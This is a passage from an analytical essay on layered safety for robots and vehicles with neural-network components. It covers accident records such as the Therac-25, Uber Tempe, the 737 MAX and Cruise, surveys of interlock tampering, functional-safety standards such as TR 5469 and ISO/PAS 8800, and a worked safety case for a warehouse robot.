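The deaths resemble the invented technician's accident more than a failure of machine perception. In 32 of the 41 cases, a robot moving under its own power struck or crushed the person. At least 24 of the deaths happened during maintenance. The records describe the work in 17 of these, and in 12 of those 17 the person was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Layne describes one worker who was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it restarted and crushed him. In the first US case, in 1979, a robot arm struck a worker and kept working, and nobody found him for 30 minutes.

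Most of the machines involved in the deaths appear to have been traditional industrial robots, so the deaths provide little evidence about neural networks. They do show that conventional protection is weakest during repairs and other non-routine work. Even a perfect person detector would help during a repair only if it stayed switched on. Layne recommends shutting off all power to a robot and locking it off before anyone does non-routine work on it.

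US deaths stayed at seven to nine in each period of five or six years, while annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. This suggests that deaths per robot fell, but the installation figures are not limited to the US, and neither figure measures how many hours people spent near the machines.

In Ohio, annual claims fell by 51 per cent between 2001 and 2020. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new robot safety standards may have contributed. The timing fits, but they had no comparison group and did not count the robots in use. Most of the injuries were minor, and some had little to do with a robot's movements. Overexertion, such as lifting robot parts, accounted for 222 claims, and slips, trips and falls for 114.

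The claims also show why it is risky to judge a safeguard without knowing how many machines have it and how many don't. Uncaged robots accounted for 336 claims and caged robots for 150. If Ohio had three times as many caged robots as uncaged ones, uncaged robots would have produced almost seven times as many claims per robot. If it had three times as many uncaged robots, caged robots would have produced about a third more claims per robot. Another 590 claims do not specify whether there was a cage. If all of those robots were uncaged, the second result would reverse, but even if all of them were caged, uncaged robots would still have the higher claim rate in the first case.

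*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, a Korean analysis, allows a rough comparison of accident rates. It counts 369 accidents between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing, which used 89 per cent of the country's industrial robots. On these figures, a manufacturing robot was involved, on average, in about three times as many accidents as a robot elsewhere. Heavier machines, longer hours or better reporting could explain the difference.

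Counts of robot accidents are uncertain because there is no standard code for them, so investigators search written descriptions for words such as "robot". OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for that word include an employee who died of natural causes. Suresh and colleagues rejected more than half of the 2,399 claims that their search found. Layne thinks his own search missed some deaths. NIOSH, the US workplace-safety institute, says in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types* that a standard classification would help investigators find cases. Such a code could also record whether the robot used a neural network and which safeguards were active. Researchers will need both details to answer questions about verified networks, however many more years of data they collect.

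### How often people defeat safeguards

Engineers calculate an interlock's reliability on the assumption that it is connected. German accident insurers have tried to find out how often interlocks and other protective devices are defeated. For *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues questioned about 1,000 safety experts and examined about 200 machines. According to DGUV, the experts estimated that people had defeated protective devices, permanently or temporarily, on at least 37 per cent of stationary industrial machines. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) instead gives 37 per cent as the share of protective devices defeated. The two shares can differ because a machine with ten safeguards counts as affected even if only one is defeated.

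The insurers repeated the study with an online survey of about 840 safety specialists between late 2019 and summer 2022. *GERMANY* (2022), a news item from EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks, reports that people had tampered with more than a quarter of machines. DGUV says the earlier study covered only metalworking, while the later one covered all industries, so the drop from 37 per cent may not be an improvement. Both figures depend on experts' estimates.

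Tampering appears to have serious consequences. EUROGIP reports that it causes about 10,000 injuries a year and that management mostly tolerates it. DGUV (2021) cites experts who attribute about a quarter of all machine accidents to tampering. If a quarter of machines have been tampered with and tampering causes a quarter of accidents, an affected machine has about 2.3 times as many accidents as an intact one. The estimates are too rough for this ratio to be precise.

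The effect on a safety case can be much larger. If the warehouse gate's interlock fails on 1 in 1,000 demands when connected, and technicians bypass it a quarter of the time, it fails on about 25 per cent of demands overall. The safety case may credit the interlock with reducing the risk by a factor of 1,000, but the actual factor is about 4. A more reliable switch would make almost no difference, because nearly all the failures come from the bypassing.

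People who tamper with guards usually have a practical reason. KANBrief attributes the tampering to machines that offer no safe way to set them up, adjust them or find faults. *Report why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks* describes similar findings from Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory. The laboratory identified poor machine design as a major influence, and operators of computer-controlled machine tools often found the guards impractical. DGUV adds that most people who work at an affected machine know about the tampering, but few feel that they are at greater risk. They may use the machine this way every day without an accident and take that as evidence that it is safe. By the 3/n rule, however, 1,000 uses without an accident are still consistent with an accident rate as high as about 1 in 330.

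### Therac-25: the missing hardware interlocks

Operating records can give failure rates, but they seldom show how several layers failed together. An investigation can reconstruct one failure second by second. But investigators rarely examine cases where the layers worked, so accident reports cannot show how often a layer fails.

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal. It could treat patients with a weak electron beam or use a far stronger beam to produce X-rays. In X-ray mode, a turntable had to put a metal target and a filter in the beam's path. If the strong beam was on and the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient received an enormous dose.

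Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard investigation of the accidents involving the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, in 1993. The earlier Therac-20 had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, but the manufacturer left more of the protection to software in the Therac-25. In Tyler, Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. The software did not detect the correction because it was still setting the machine's magnets, which took about 8 seconds.

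Comparing the Therac-20 with the Therac-25 is close to a controlled experiment. Both machines had the same software error, but when users triggered it on the Therac-20, the hardware blew a fuse instead of irradiating the patient. The Therac-20's years without overdoses were therefore evidence that its hardware protection worked, not that its software was correct.

Other layers in the Therac-25 failed too. The overdose saturated the sensors that measured the beam, so the display showed too small a dose. The machine also produced harmless error messages so often that operators were used to pressing a key to continue. The operator in Tyler pressed the key, and the patient received a second overdose.

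The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients with the machine before the first accident. By the 3/n rule, that record could not rule out an accident rate of about one in 170 patients. The manufacturer's safety analysis gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy, but it left out programming errors.

### Uber in Tempe: the emergency braking that was switched off

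An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how the perception system's classification of her changed and what the other safety layers did.

The car was a Volvo with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber's system disabled both whenever the computer was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the encounter with its system switched on. The car avoided the collision in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three, compared with about 39 in the actual crash.

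Uber's software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. It then waited 1 second by design, because Uber wanted to avoid hard braking for false alarms and expected the human operator to take over. Braking immediately from 43 miles per hour at 7 metres per second squared would probably have reduced the impact speed to below 20 miles per hour.

The operator was looking at a phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one a few months earlier. This weakened the human layer while making it more important, and Uber had no effective way to check that the remaining operator was paying attention.

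### Boeing 737 MAX: one sensor at a time

Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs with a function called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down if the wing met the air at too steep an angle. MCAS was ordinary software with no neural network.

The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the active sensor on the Lion Air aircraft read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS therefore pushed the nose down unnecessarily, and did so again each time the pilots corrected it. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before losing control.

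MCAS did what its designers had specified, given the sensor's reading. A proof that the program met its specification would have succeeded without preventing the crashes. A comparison with the second sensor would have detected the fault, though not which sensor was right. MCAS could then have switched itself off, because the aircraft can fly without it. Boeing's revised version compares the two sensors and switches off when they disagree.

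Boeing also relied on the pilots as a safety layer, assuming they would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. The day before the crash, another crew had survived the same fault on the same aircraft by switching off the electric trim. The crew of the fatal flight faced several confusing warnings at once and did not know that MCAS existed.

### Cruise in San Francisco: a fallback in the wrong situation

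In October 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

The fullest account comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired, and the engineering consultancy Exponent. The software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. After a side impact, it was programmed to move the car out of traffic instead of keeping it where it was. A camera had part of the pedestrian's legs in view, but the software did not track her.

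Pulling over is a sensible fallback after many minor crashes, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash, but it is safe only if nobody is under the car. A Simplex proof about this fallback would have had to assume that nobody was there, and the car had no reliable way to check. Cruise recalled all 950 of its driverless cars to change the software. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, although Bloomfield and Rushby think the company's poor initial response to the accident probably made the reaction more severe.

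The Uber and Cruise accidents are useful because each layer that failed has an equivalent in a machine with a verified network. Both companies' cars used learned perception, but neither is known to have contained a verified network, so the accidents are not evidence of how well such a network works alongside other layers.

### Whether extra layers can make a system less safe

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Their parts interact in ways that nobody planned, and one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. A safety device adds another part that can interact with the rest. One of his examples is the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where designers had added zirconium plates as a safety measure. In 1966 a piece came loose and blocked the coolant flow, and some of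 the fuel melted.

Leveson objects that redundancy protects against parts that break, while many accidents involve parts that work exactly as specified. Her hazard analysis method, STPA, starts from the commands in a system. For each command, analysts ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or late, or stop it too soon. For the Cruise car, they would ask when "pull over" is dangerous. For the warehouse robot, they would ask when it is dangerous to restart after the gate closes, and one answer is when the technician is still inside.

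Critics also argue that extra protection can make people careless. The Uber operator was supervising a car that usually drove itself well, and the Therac-25's manufacturer reused software that had seemed safe in an older machine.

Defenders of layered safety can answer that these accidents happened because layers were missing or depended on each other, which is a reason to build the layers properly. Much of the evidence fits both interpretations.

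| Accident | The defenders' reading | The critics' reading |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | There was no independent hardware interlock | The old interlocks had hidden the software's faults and made it look safe |
| Uber | The company disabled the car's emergency braking | Fear of false alarms and reliance on the operator weakened two layers |
| 737 MAX | MCAS relied on one sensor | An added automatic function fought the pilots |
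| Cruise | The car could not reliably detect a person underneath | A manoeuvre intended to reduce danger caused the second injury |

Defenders of layered safety explain the Therac-25 accidents better than the critics do, because hardware interlocks on the earlier Therac-20 prevented similar overdoses. But the critics better explain the Cruise accident. A second pull-over system would have dragged the pedestrian just as far, and the designers had to realise that pulling over could be dangerous before they could guard against it.

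Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of the critics' case. They attribute the 737 MAX, Chernobyl and Three Mile Island accidents to unexpected interactions, which are sometimes set off by a broken part. They add that designers often define a system too narrowly, leaving out the people and organisations around it. They still recommend defence in depth for machines with learned components, because these components currently fail often enough to be a major danger by themselves.

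Whether another layer helps depends partly on how dangerous the machine already is. Suppose, with invented figures, that the warehouse robot would injure someone once in 10 years and a new layer prevents 90 per cent of those injuries. The layer is worthwhile unless it causes more than 0.09 injuries a year. If the robot would injure someone only once in 10,000 years, the limit falls to 0.00009 a year, or one injury in about 11,000 years. No team could test the new layer long enough to confirm that it stays below that limit.

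A new safety layer can reduce injuries even if it makes people more careless. If it catches 90 per cent of dangerous situations but makes people twice as likely to cause one, injuries still fall by 80 per cent. People would have to become ten times as likely to cause a dangerous situation to cancel the benefit. But if nobody has connected the layer, people may become careless and get no protection in return.

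The harm a safety layer can cause also depends on what actions it can take. MCAS could push an aircraft's nose down and the Cruise fallback could move a car, so a wrong action by either could injure someone directly. The warehouse scanner can only stop a robot that is safe when stationary, so a false stop usually just delays a delivery.

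## What standards and regulators accept

A new machine has no operating record, so somebody has to judge from other evidence whether its safety layers are good enough. Standards committees and regulators make many of these judgements in advance. A standard records what a committee of experts agreed and, unlike a regulation, is not law. Carole Franklin of the trade association A3 told ZDNet Korea that companies still have to follow a standard once their customers or regulators ask for certification.

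Some of these judgements have experimental support. For example, the German accident insurers' virtual-robot experiment supported the walking speed that ISO 13855 assumes. Judgements about neural networks are newer and rest mainly on published research and on experience with ordinary software.

### Roles and technology classes in TR 5469

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems*, usually known as TR 5469, in January 2024. It applies to every industry and is still current. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is the Indian edition, with identical text. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives information and advice but sets no requirements. The committee notes that established functional safety standards do not cover AI, and that some forbid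 it.

The committee classifies each use of AI in two ways. The usage level describes the AI's role.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | The perception network, if the monitor counts as a safety function |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but without automatic decisions | A network that checks the scanner's window for dirt |
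| B1 | A development tool for a function that can decide automatically | A language model that drafts the monitor's program |
| B2 | A development tool for a function that cannot | A language model that drafts a program for a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The control network, which changes how often the scanner has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A network on another computer that forecasts orders |

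The technology class describes how well developers can assure the AI. The existing standards are enough for class I, and developers can find additional methods to fill the gaps for class II. The committee knew of no adequate methods for class III, so there is no accepted way to assure class III technology except at level D. At that level, the existing standards are enough for all three classes because the AI cannot affect the safety function.

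Only level D allows AI to keep learning while the machine is in use. Neural Simplex, which retrains its network while the fallback controls the machine, would therefore be hard to fit into this scheme unless its designers isolated the network completely.

If the designers count the warehouse robot's monitor as a safety function, the perception network becomes part of that function, because the monitor uses the network's distance estimate. The network is then at level A1. If they rely on the scanner instead and claim nothing for the monitor, the network can move to level C.

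But level C is meant for AI whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. With the earlier figures of one dangerous command every 1,000 hours and one scanner failure in 1,000 demands, a dangerous command gets past the scanner about once in 114 years. If a faulty network issued one every hour, one would get past about every six weeks. A safety case that relies on the networks to keep demands on the scanner rare may therefore need more evidence about them than level C suggests.

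A proof is most useful for deciding the technology class. The committee accepts that developers can sometimes analyse and verify learned parameters after training, and then treat the model as class I, but adds that neural networks are often too complex for this. The robot's control network has only two inputs, so its developers could reasonably argue that it belongs in class I. Their argument would be much weaker for the perception network.

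Reaching class I affects which methods developers can use for the network, but not the rating the scanner needs. Nemko, a Norwegian certification company, also lists the lack of a numerical link between AI and SILs as a limitation of TR 5469. An assessor who accepted the control network as class I would still have no figure for how much it reduced the risk.

### What TR 5469 recommends for monitors and diverse channels

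The committee behind TR 5469 prefers an architecture that tolerates a network's failures to one that depends only on improving the network. It describes three arrangements, and notes that one of them can be sufficient:

- a conventional backup that takes over when a monitor detects danger;
- a supervisor that keeps the network's outputs within safe limits;
- several networks whose outputs a voter combines.

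The first two correspond to the Simplex architecture and the command-correcting filter. The committee warns that a supervisor with very tight limits can cancel the benefit of the network, because the machine then behaves like the limiter. It also warns that simple limits on inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data. The mistaken 12-metre estimate, for example, would have passed such limits.

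A monitor may itself use AI if its designers can justify its independence from the main system. Bloomfield and Rushby are stricter, since every arrangement they treat as fully assured has a conventionally engineered backup.

The advice on redundant networks is weaker. The committee suggests making them diverse by using different teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors and hardware. Designers can then use verification and simulation to argue that the networks have no common-cause failures. But simulation cannot rule them out. By the 3/n rule, about 3 million independent simulated encounters without a shared miss would support a shared-miss rate below one in a million, provided the simulator produced hard scenes as often as they really occur.

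The committee is also cautious about relying on people as supervisors. In its example, a self-driving car slows down for black ice. The driver, who doesn't know about the ice, thinks the car is being too careful and takes over, which causes the danger the automatic system was avoiding.

Traditional requirements do not permit AI in safety circuits. In *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems*, Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues (2024) argue that AI could make dangerous errors less likely if used as an additional, different channel. They also think its suitability may be easier to justify if it only performs diagnostic checks or runs in parallel with a conventional safety function. One of them works for the certification group TÜV Nord, so this is partly an assessor's view.

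### TS 22440, the planned successor

ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is meant to turn this advice into requirements. It will be a technical specification in several parts. ISO/IEC deleted an earlier single-document version of the project in May 2024. The comment period for the committee draft of the third part, which gives examples, closed in April 2026. In June, NVIDIA still called TS 22440 an "emerging" standard.

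According to BSI, the British standards body, the project is meant to fill a gap that makes AI hard for industries to adopt. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project page for the first part, lists the same three subjects as TR 5469: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI-controlled machine, and AI as a development tool. Developers are to use this part together with the existing functional safety standards, so the robot's scanner would still need a rating under those standards.

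Riccardo Mariani, a vice president at NVIDIA, told ZDNet Korea that the requirements become stricter with the complexity of the model and the level at which developers use it. He recommends redundancy, diversity and monitoring, and switching to another system when the machine leaves its operating domain or the network becomes too uncertain.

NVIDIA, which sells the Halos safety system for robots, says it convenes the work on both TS 22440 and IEC 61508. Companies often supply the experts for such committees because they know the technology, and other members can object to a draft. But the result will still be a judgement negotiated partly by companies with a commercial interest in it, and nobody yet knows how machines built to it will perform.

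### Cars: ISO/PAS 8800

Carmakers already had two relevant standards. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448 deals with functions that are inadequate even without a fault, such as a working camera system that fails to recognise a pedestrian. In 2024, ISO added a document on AI, ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*). *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that developers are meant to use it with the other two.

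Engineers start with the safety requirements for the whole car, assign some of them to the AI system, and then derive more detailed ones. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists what they should draw on, including a definition of the possible inputs, a safety analysis, and weaknesses that emerge in operation. If the AI system cannot meet a requirement, the engineers may have to change the design of the rest of the car. According to ISO, the work also covers architectural measures against failures and the evidence for an overall safety argument.

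ISO published PAS 8800 in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which it can issue faster than a full standard. ISO has since registered a project for a multi-part standard. One part will give general requirements for any kind of AI, and later parts will cover particular methods such as machine learning.

A separate international project, led by Chinese and US experts, would add numerical failure limits. China's standards administration has approved the project, according to *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a Chinese state-media report from September. Li Bo, a researcher at the Chinese automotive standards institute, gives a limit of one incident per 10,000 operating hours, which engineers would then divide among the AI subsystems.

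That limit is ten times the highest rate of dangerous failures that SIL 1 allows, although Li does not say how many of the incidents would be dangerous. At an average of 30 miles per hour, a car covers 300,000 miles in 10,000 hours. US drivers have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles. For a car that only just met the limit to match that rate, its other layers would have to keep all but about 1 in 330 incidents from becoming fatal.

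### Robots and machinery

ISO published the current edition of ISO 10218, its standard for industrial robots, in 2025. It has two parts, one for robot manufacturers and one for the companies that install the robots. The new edition incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share a space with people, and its functional safety requirements are more explicit. The warehouse robot is closer to a driverless truck, which has its own standard, ISO 3691-4.

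Robots that have to balance will have a separate standard, ISO 25785-1. Franklin told ZDNet Korea that ISO approved the project in May 2025 and aims to publish the standard around May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. They could not easily agree on a definition of "humanoid", so the standard will cover industrial mobile robots that can fall over when they lose power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. Digit 5 could reach its first customers about a year before the standard is due.

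Klüver and colleagues note that the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which counts safety software as a safety component, applies from January 2027. The regulation is stricter about safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Manufacturers cannot approve these without an assessment by an outside body. The same applies to a machine with such a system built in, although the outside body assesses only that system.

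The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that its developers freeze after training. In ordinary English, a frozen network does not evolve, because its weights stay the same until somebody replaces them. But its behaviour came from machine learning, and an outside assessor would be just as useful for a frozen network that misses people. A cautious manufacturer would plan for the outside assessment. A proof would not settle whether the assessment is required, because that depends on the type of component.

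The warehouse robot's makers could avoid the problem if the scanner, gate and emergency stop performed all the safety functions. If they also claimed that the monitor performed a safety function, the perception network would be part of that function and the wording would matter.

The EU also changed the timetable of its separate AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force in July 2026. The act's duties on high-risk systems will now start in December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). Manufacturers will therefore have to comply with the Machinery Regulation for most of 2027 before any of those duties apply.

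### Aviation

Aircraft developers assign each function a development assurance level (DAL) from A to E. Level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, and level C is for those whose failure would be major but less severe. The usual development standards are based on a fixed sequence of documented phases. Developers of neural networks instead train, test and retrain them repeatedly, which makes those standards hard to apply.

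The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with a concept paper on what it calls learning assurance. Christensen and colleagues describe its process as W-shaped. The conventional V-shaped process goes down from requirements to a program and back up through tests. EASA adds phases for training the network and verifying the trained model. It wants developers to:

- put a quantified limit on how much worse the network performs on new data;
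- verify the network against a formal specification;
- show that its behaviour is stable throughout the operating domain, including unusual cases.

Statistical tests alone cannot meet these objectives, so formal proof has a clearer role here than in most other sectors. But proving a single property, such as property 3 of ACAS Xu, would meet only a small part of them.

Researchers have shown that learned components can be compatible with existing processes up to level C, but so far only for selected applications, such as recognising runway signs. Above that level, Christensen and colleagues conclude that developers need assurance methods designed for AI. They also warn that a wrong collision-avoidance advisory could be catastrophic, so the ACAS Xu networks would probably need more assurance than anyone has demonstrated with existing processes.

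The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are preparing a joint standard, AS6983, which Christensen and colleagues say is due in 2026. Other researchers have already matched a Safety Net to the standard's objectives. They argue that exact agreement with the original table amounts to an exhaustive check against the specification. The argument is good where a complete table exists, but nobody has one for a network that reads runway signs.

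### Process plants and nuclear plants

The process-industry standard IEC 61511 does not consider neural networks as part of a safety system. Fink and colleagues, who work with industrial controls at CERN, therefore turn to TR 5469, PAS 8800 and ISO/IEC 24029, which covers the robustness of neural networks. They report that all three recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. A chemical company could use this advice to improve a network that controls a reactor, but would have no established route for using the network as the emergency shutdown.

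In 2024, the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators jointly published principles for AI in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. Under these principles, the scrutiny an AI system needs depends on the consequences of its failure and how autonomously it acts. A network that helps to schedule maintenance would need much less evidence than one that could shut down a reactor or prevent a shutdown.

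A network inside a protection system would also have to satisfy older rules, such as the NRC's rule against relying only on one layer. Under the recommended UK common-cause limit, a developer could not use a proof to claim that two protection systems together have a failure probability below 10⁻⁵.

### Whether a proof can lower another layer's rating

Standards in several sectors already let designers give one layer a lower rating because another is present. Under IEC 61508, two sufficiently independent elements that each meet SIL 1's requirements against design errors can together count as meeting SIL 2's. In cars, where ratings run from A to D, two independent elements at level B can meet a requirement at level D. In aircraft, if only the joint failure of two independent functions would be catastrophic, developers can assign level B to both instead of level A to one.

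These rules depend on how independent the elements are and how well each one was developed. No sector appears to have a rule that allows another element a lower rating because of a proof about a network.

| Sector | Documents on learned components, late 2026 | What can reduce the demand on another layer | What a proof about a network could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| General functional safety | TR 5469 is current; TS 22440 is in preparation | A second, independent element | A case for treating the network as class I |
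| Cars | ISO/PAS 8800 is current; a full standard is in preparation | A second, independent element | Evidence for the requirements assigned to the network |
| Machinery and robots | The Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027; ISO 25785-1 is due in 2028 | A safer design or another rated safeguard | Evidence for an outside assessor |
| Aviation | EASA has issued guidance; AS6983 is forthcoming | A second, independent function | Evidence for some learning-assurance objectives |
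| Process plants | IEC 61511 does not consider neural networks | Independent protection layers | Support for a lower rate of dangerous commands, within the limit for ordinary control systems |
| Nuclear plants | Regulators have issued joint principles | A diverse protection system, subject to a common-cause limit | Supporting evidence for the network |

Standards treat ordinary software similarly. DO-333, a supplement to the aviation software standard DO-178C, lets developers replace some tests of a program with formal proofs, but the rest of the aircraft still has to meet its own requirements.

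A proof could still help indirectly. Suppose the warehouse robot's developers built a second verified network with its own distance sensor and brakes. If an assessor accepted that this new channel's development met SIL 1's requirements and that the channel was independent of the scanner stop, the two channels together could meet SIL 2's requirements against design errors. The proof would be part of the evidence for the new channel, but the developers would also need evidence about its specification, computer and sensor. Together, the two channels would still have to meet SIL 2's limit on hardware failures.

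## How a safety case combines the layers

No rule sets how much a proof should count, so a machine's developers have to justify the weight they give it in the safety case. In the warehouse robot's safety case, simply multiplying the layers' failure probabilities together would be a mistake.

### The warehouse robot's case

Suppose, as before, that the robot would injure someone once a year without its protective layers, and that the target is once in 1,000 years. The scanner stop fails on 1 demand in 100 and the gate interlock on 1 in 10. Multiplying these gives 1 in 1,000, which appears to meet the target.

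But the two layers protect against different accidents. Suppose 90 per cent of the unprotected injuries happen to people who walk in while the robot is running, and 10 per cent to people who are still inside when somebody restarts it. The scanner's 1.8-metre field is too short for someone walking towards the robot at full speed, so only the gate protects the first group. The gate is shut during a restart, so only the scanner protects the second. The injury rate is therefore

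0.9 × 1/10 + 0.1 × 1/100 = 0.091 a year,

or about once in 11 years. Failure probabilities multiply only when both layers can act in the same accident.

The developers respond by fitting a longer-range scanner, which slows the robot as someone approaches and fails to stop it on 1 demand in 200. They also add a trapped key, which fails to prevent a restart 1 time in 10. The gate and the scanner still rely on the same brakes, which fail on 1 demand in 10,000.

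| Hazard | Injuries a year without protection | What has to fail | Injuries a year with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody walks in while the robot is running | 0.9 | The gate interlock and the scanner | 0.00045 |
| The same | 0.9 | The brakes | 0.00009 |
| Somebody restarts the robot with a person inside | 0.1 | The trapped key and the scanner | 0.00005 |

The total is 0.00059 injuries a year, or about one every 1,700 years. A full case would cover more hazards, such as hard braking that throws a badly stacked pallet onto someone.

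The top claim is that the robot injures someone less than once in 1,000 years in a dry, fenced aisle. The claims below it are:

| Claim | Main evidence | Use in the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| The control network commands a stop for every estimate up to 3.5 metres and every speed up to 2 metres per second | Proofs from two separately written verifiers; a check that the robot runs the same weights | No credit |
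| The perception network detects most people in the aisle | Tests on recorded images | No credit |
| The monitor brakes when the estimated room reaches its limit | The Simplex proof; timing measurements | No credit |
| The emergency stop works when somebody presses it | Regular tests of each button | No credit |
| The scanner stop works on 199 demands in 200 | Its integrity rating; trials with a dummy | A factor of 200 |
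| The gate interlock works on 9 demands in 10 | Wiring tests; inspections for bypasses | A factor of 10 |
| The trapped key prevents 9 mistaken restarts in 10 | Records of who took a key and when | A factor of 10 |
| The brakes work on all but 1 demand in 10,000 | Stopping tests with a full load | Limits the total |
| Apart from the brakes, the gate, key and scanner fail separately | A search for shared power, wiring, dirt and human habits | Allows the multiplication |

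The fence has no separate row because the gate is its weak point. The claim about separate failures is the easiest to leave out because no component corresponds to it.

### Dust, an update and a strip of tape

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates for the UK's defence laboratory, use the term "defeater" for a specific doubt about a claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt it even though it may still be true.

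Suppose that 1 per cent of the time, dust is thick enough to hide people from both the scanner and the camera. If dangerous encounters were no more common in dust than at other times, the gate and key alone would have to prevent 0.01 potential injuries a year. They would fail to prevent a tenth of them, and the total would rise to about one injury in 630 years.

But the camera normally prevents many encounters from becoming dangerous. If losing it makes dangerous encounters ten times as common, the total injury rate rises to about one in 95 years. The figure of one unprotected injury a year was therefore also a claim, and it depended on the networks even though the safety case officially gave them no credit. Dust invalidates that claim, the claim about the scanner and the claim that the failures are separate.

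The developers could restore the scanner claim by testing the scanner with a dummy in measured amounts of dust, or by using a scanner that treats a lost signal as an obstacle. Otherwise, they could limit the operating domain to clear air and fit a sensor that stops the robot when it detects dust.

If the developers retrain both networks, they can no longer rely on the claim about the control network, the image tests or the estimate of unprotected injuries. The claims about the scanner, gate, key and brakes still hold. To restore the rest, the developers have to run the verifiers again, repeat the image tests, and run the new networks for a while without control of the robot to compare their commands with those of the old networks.

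If the developers retrain only the perception network, the proof still holds, but the robot may become more dangerous. If they had credited the control network with a factor of 10 and left out the gate, retraining the control network would leave the top claim unsupported until they had a new proof.

If a technician tapes a spare magnet over the gate switch, the safety case's claim about the gate no longer holds, and the injury rate rises to about one in 220 years. The same technician may also leave a spare key in the lock. The scanner is then the only layer left, and the rate rises to one in 200 years.

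Removing the tape repairs the switch but does not restore the claim, because the claim covers every working day. The developers need evidence that people have stopped defeating the interlock. They could compare the repair log with the record of gate openings, because a cleared jam with no recorded opening suggests a bypass. They could also show that a slow mode has removed the reason people taped the switch.

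### How much credit to give the network

Bloomfield and Rushby would probably approve of giving the verified network no credit. They call this end of the spectrum the dependability perspective and liken it to an older practice for bought-in software whose development engineers could not check. Engineers still used such software in critical systems, but relied on other parts to contain its failures.

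In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) urge engineers to pursue "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI". They argue that testing alone cannot establish a very low failure rate, so confidence has to come from understanding how a system works. Developers arrive at a neural network's inner workings by experiment, and its behaviour is too opaque for that kind of understanding. The safety argument should therefore rest on simpler parts that engineers do understand.

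Bloomfield and Rushby call the alternative the trustworthiness perspective, whose supporters seek assurance for the network itself through careful training, testing and analysis. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), proposes an ambitious version that combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what is acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI system meets the specification in that model. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such proposals speculative.

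A more modest version, called AMLAS, comes from the University of York. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers use it to build a safety case for a network while they train it. The researchers expect the rest of the machine to have recovery mechanisms too, so the safety case does not have to rely entirely on the network.

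The two sides disagree about whether anyone can understand a learned component well enough. The dependability argument seems too strong for the robot's control network. That network has two inputs and a verifier can cover every combination in the stated range, so it matters little that nobody can explain the individual weights. The doubt is justified for the perception network, because a guaranteed-safe proof would need a reliable model of how people appear to the camera.

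The two views also differ over whether a monitor can work without learned components. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that monitors on roads often cannot, and conclude that both perspectives are needed. They want AI-based checkers to be different from the systems they monitor and "demonstrably more reliable". Demonstrating this would require strong evidence about a network, which the trustworthiness methods are meant to provide. The two views are therefore closer for a car than for the warehouse robot, where a scanner with no learned components can detect people.

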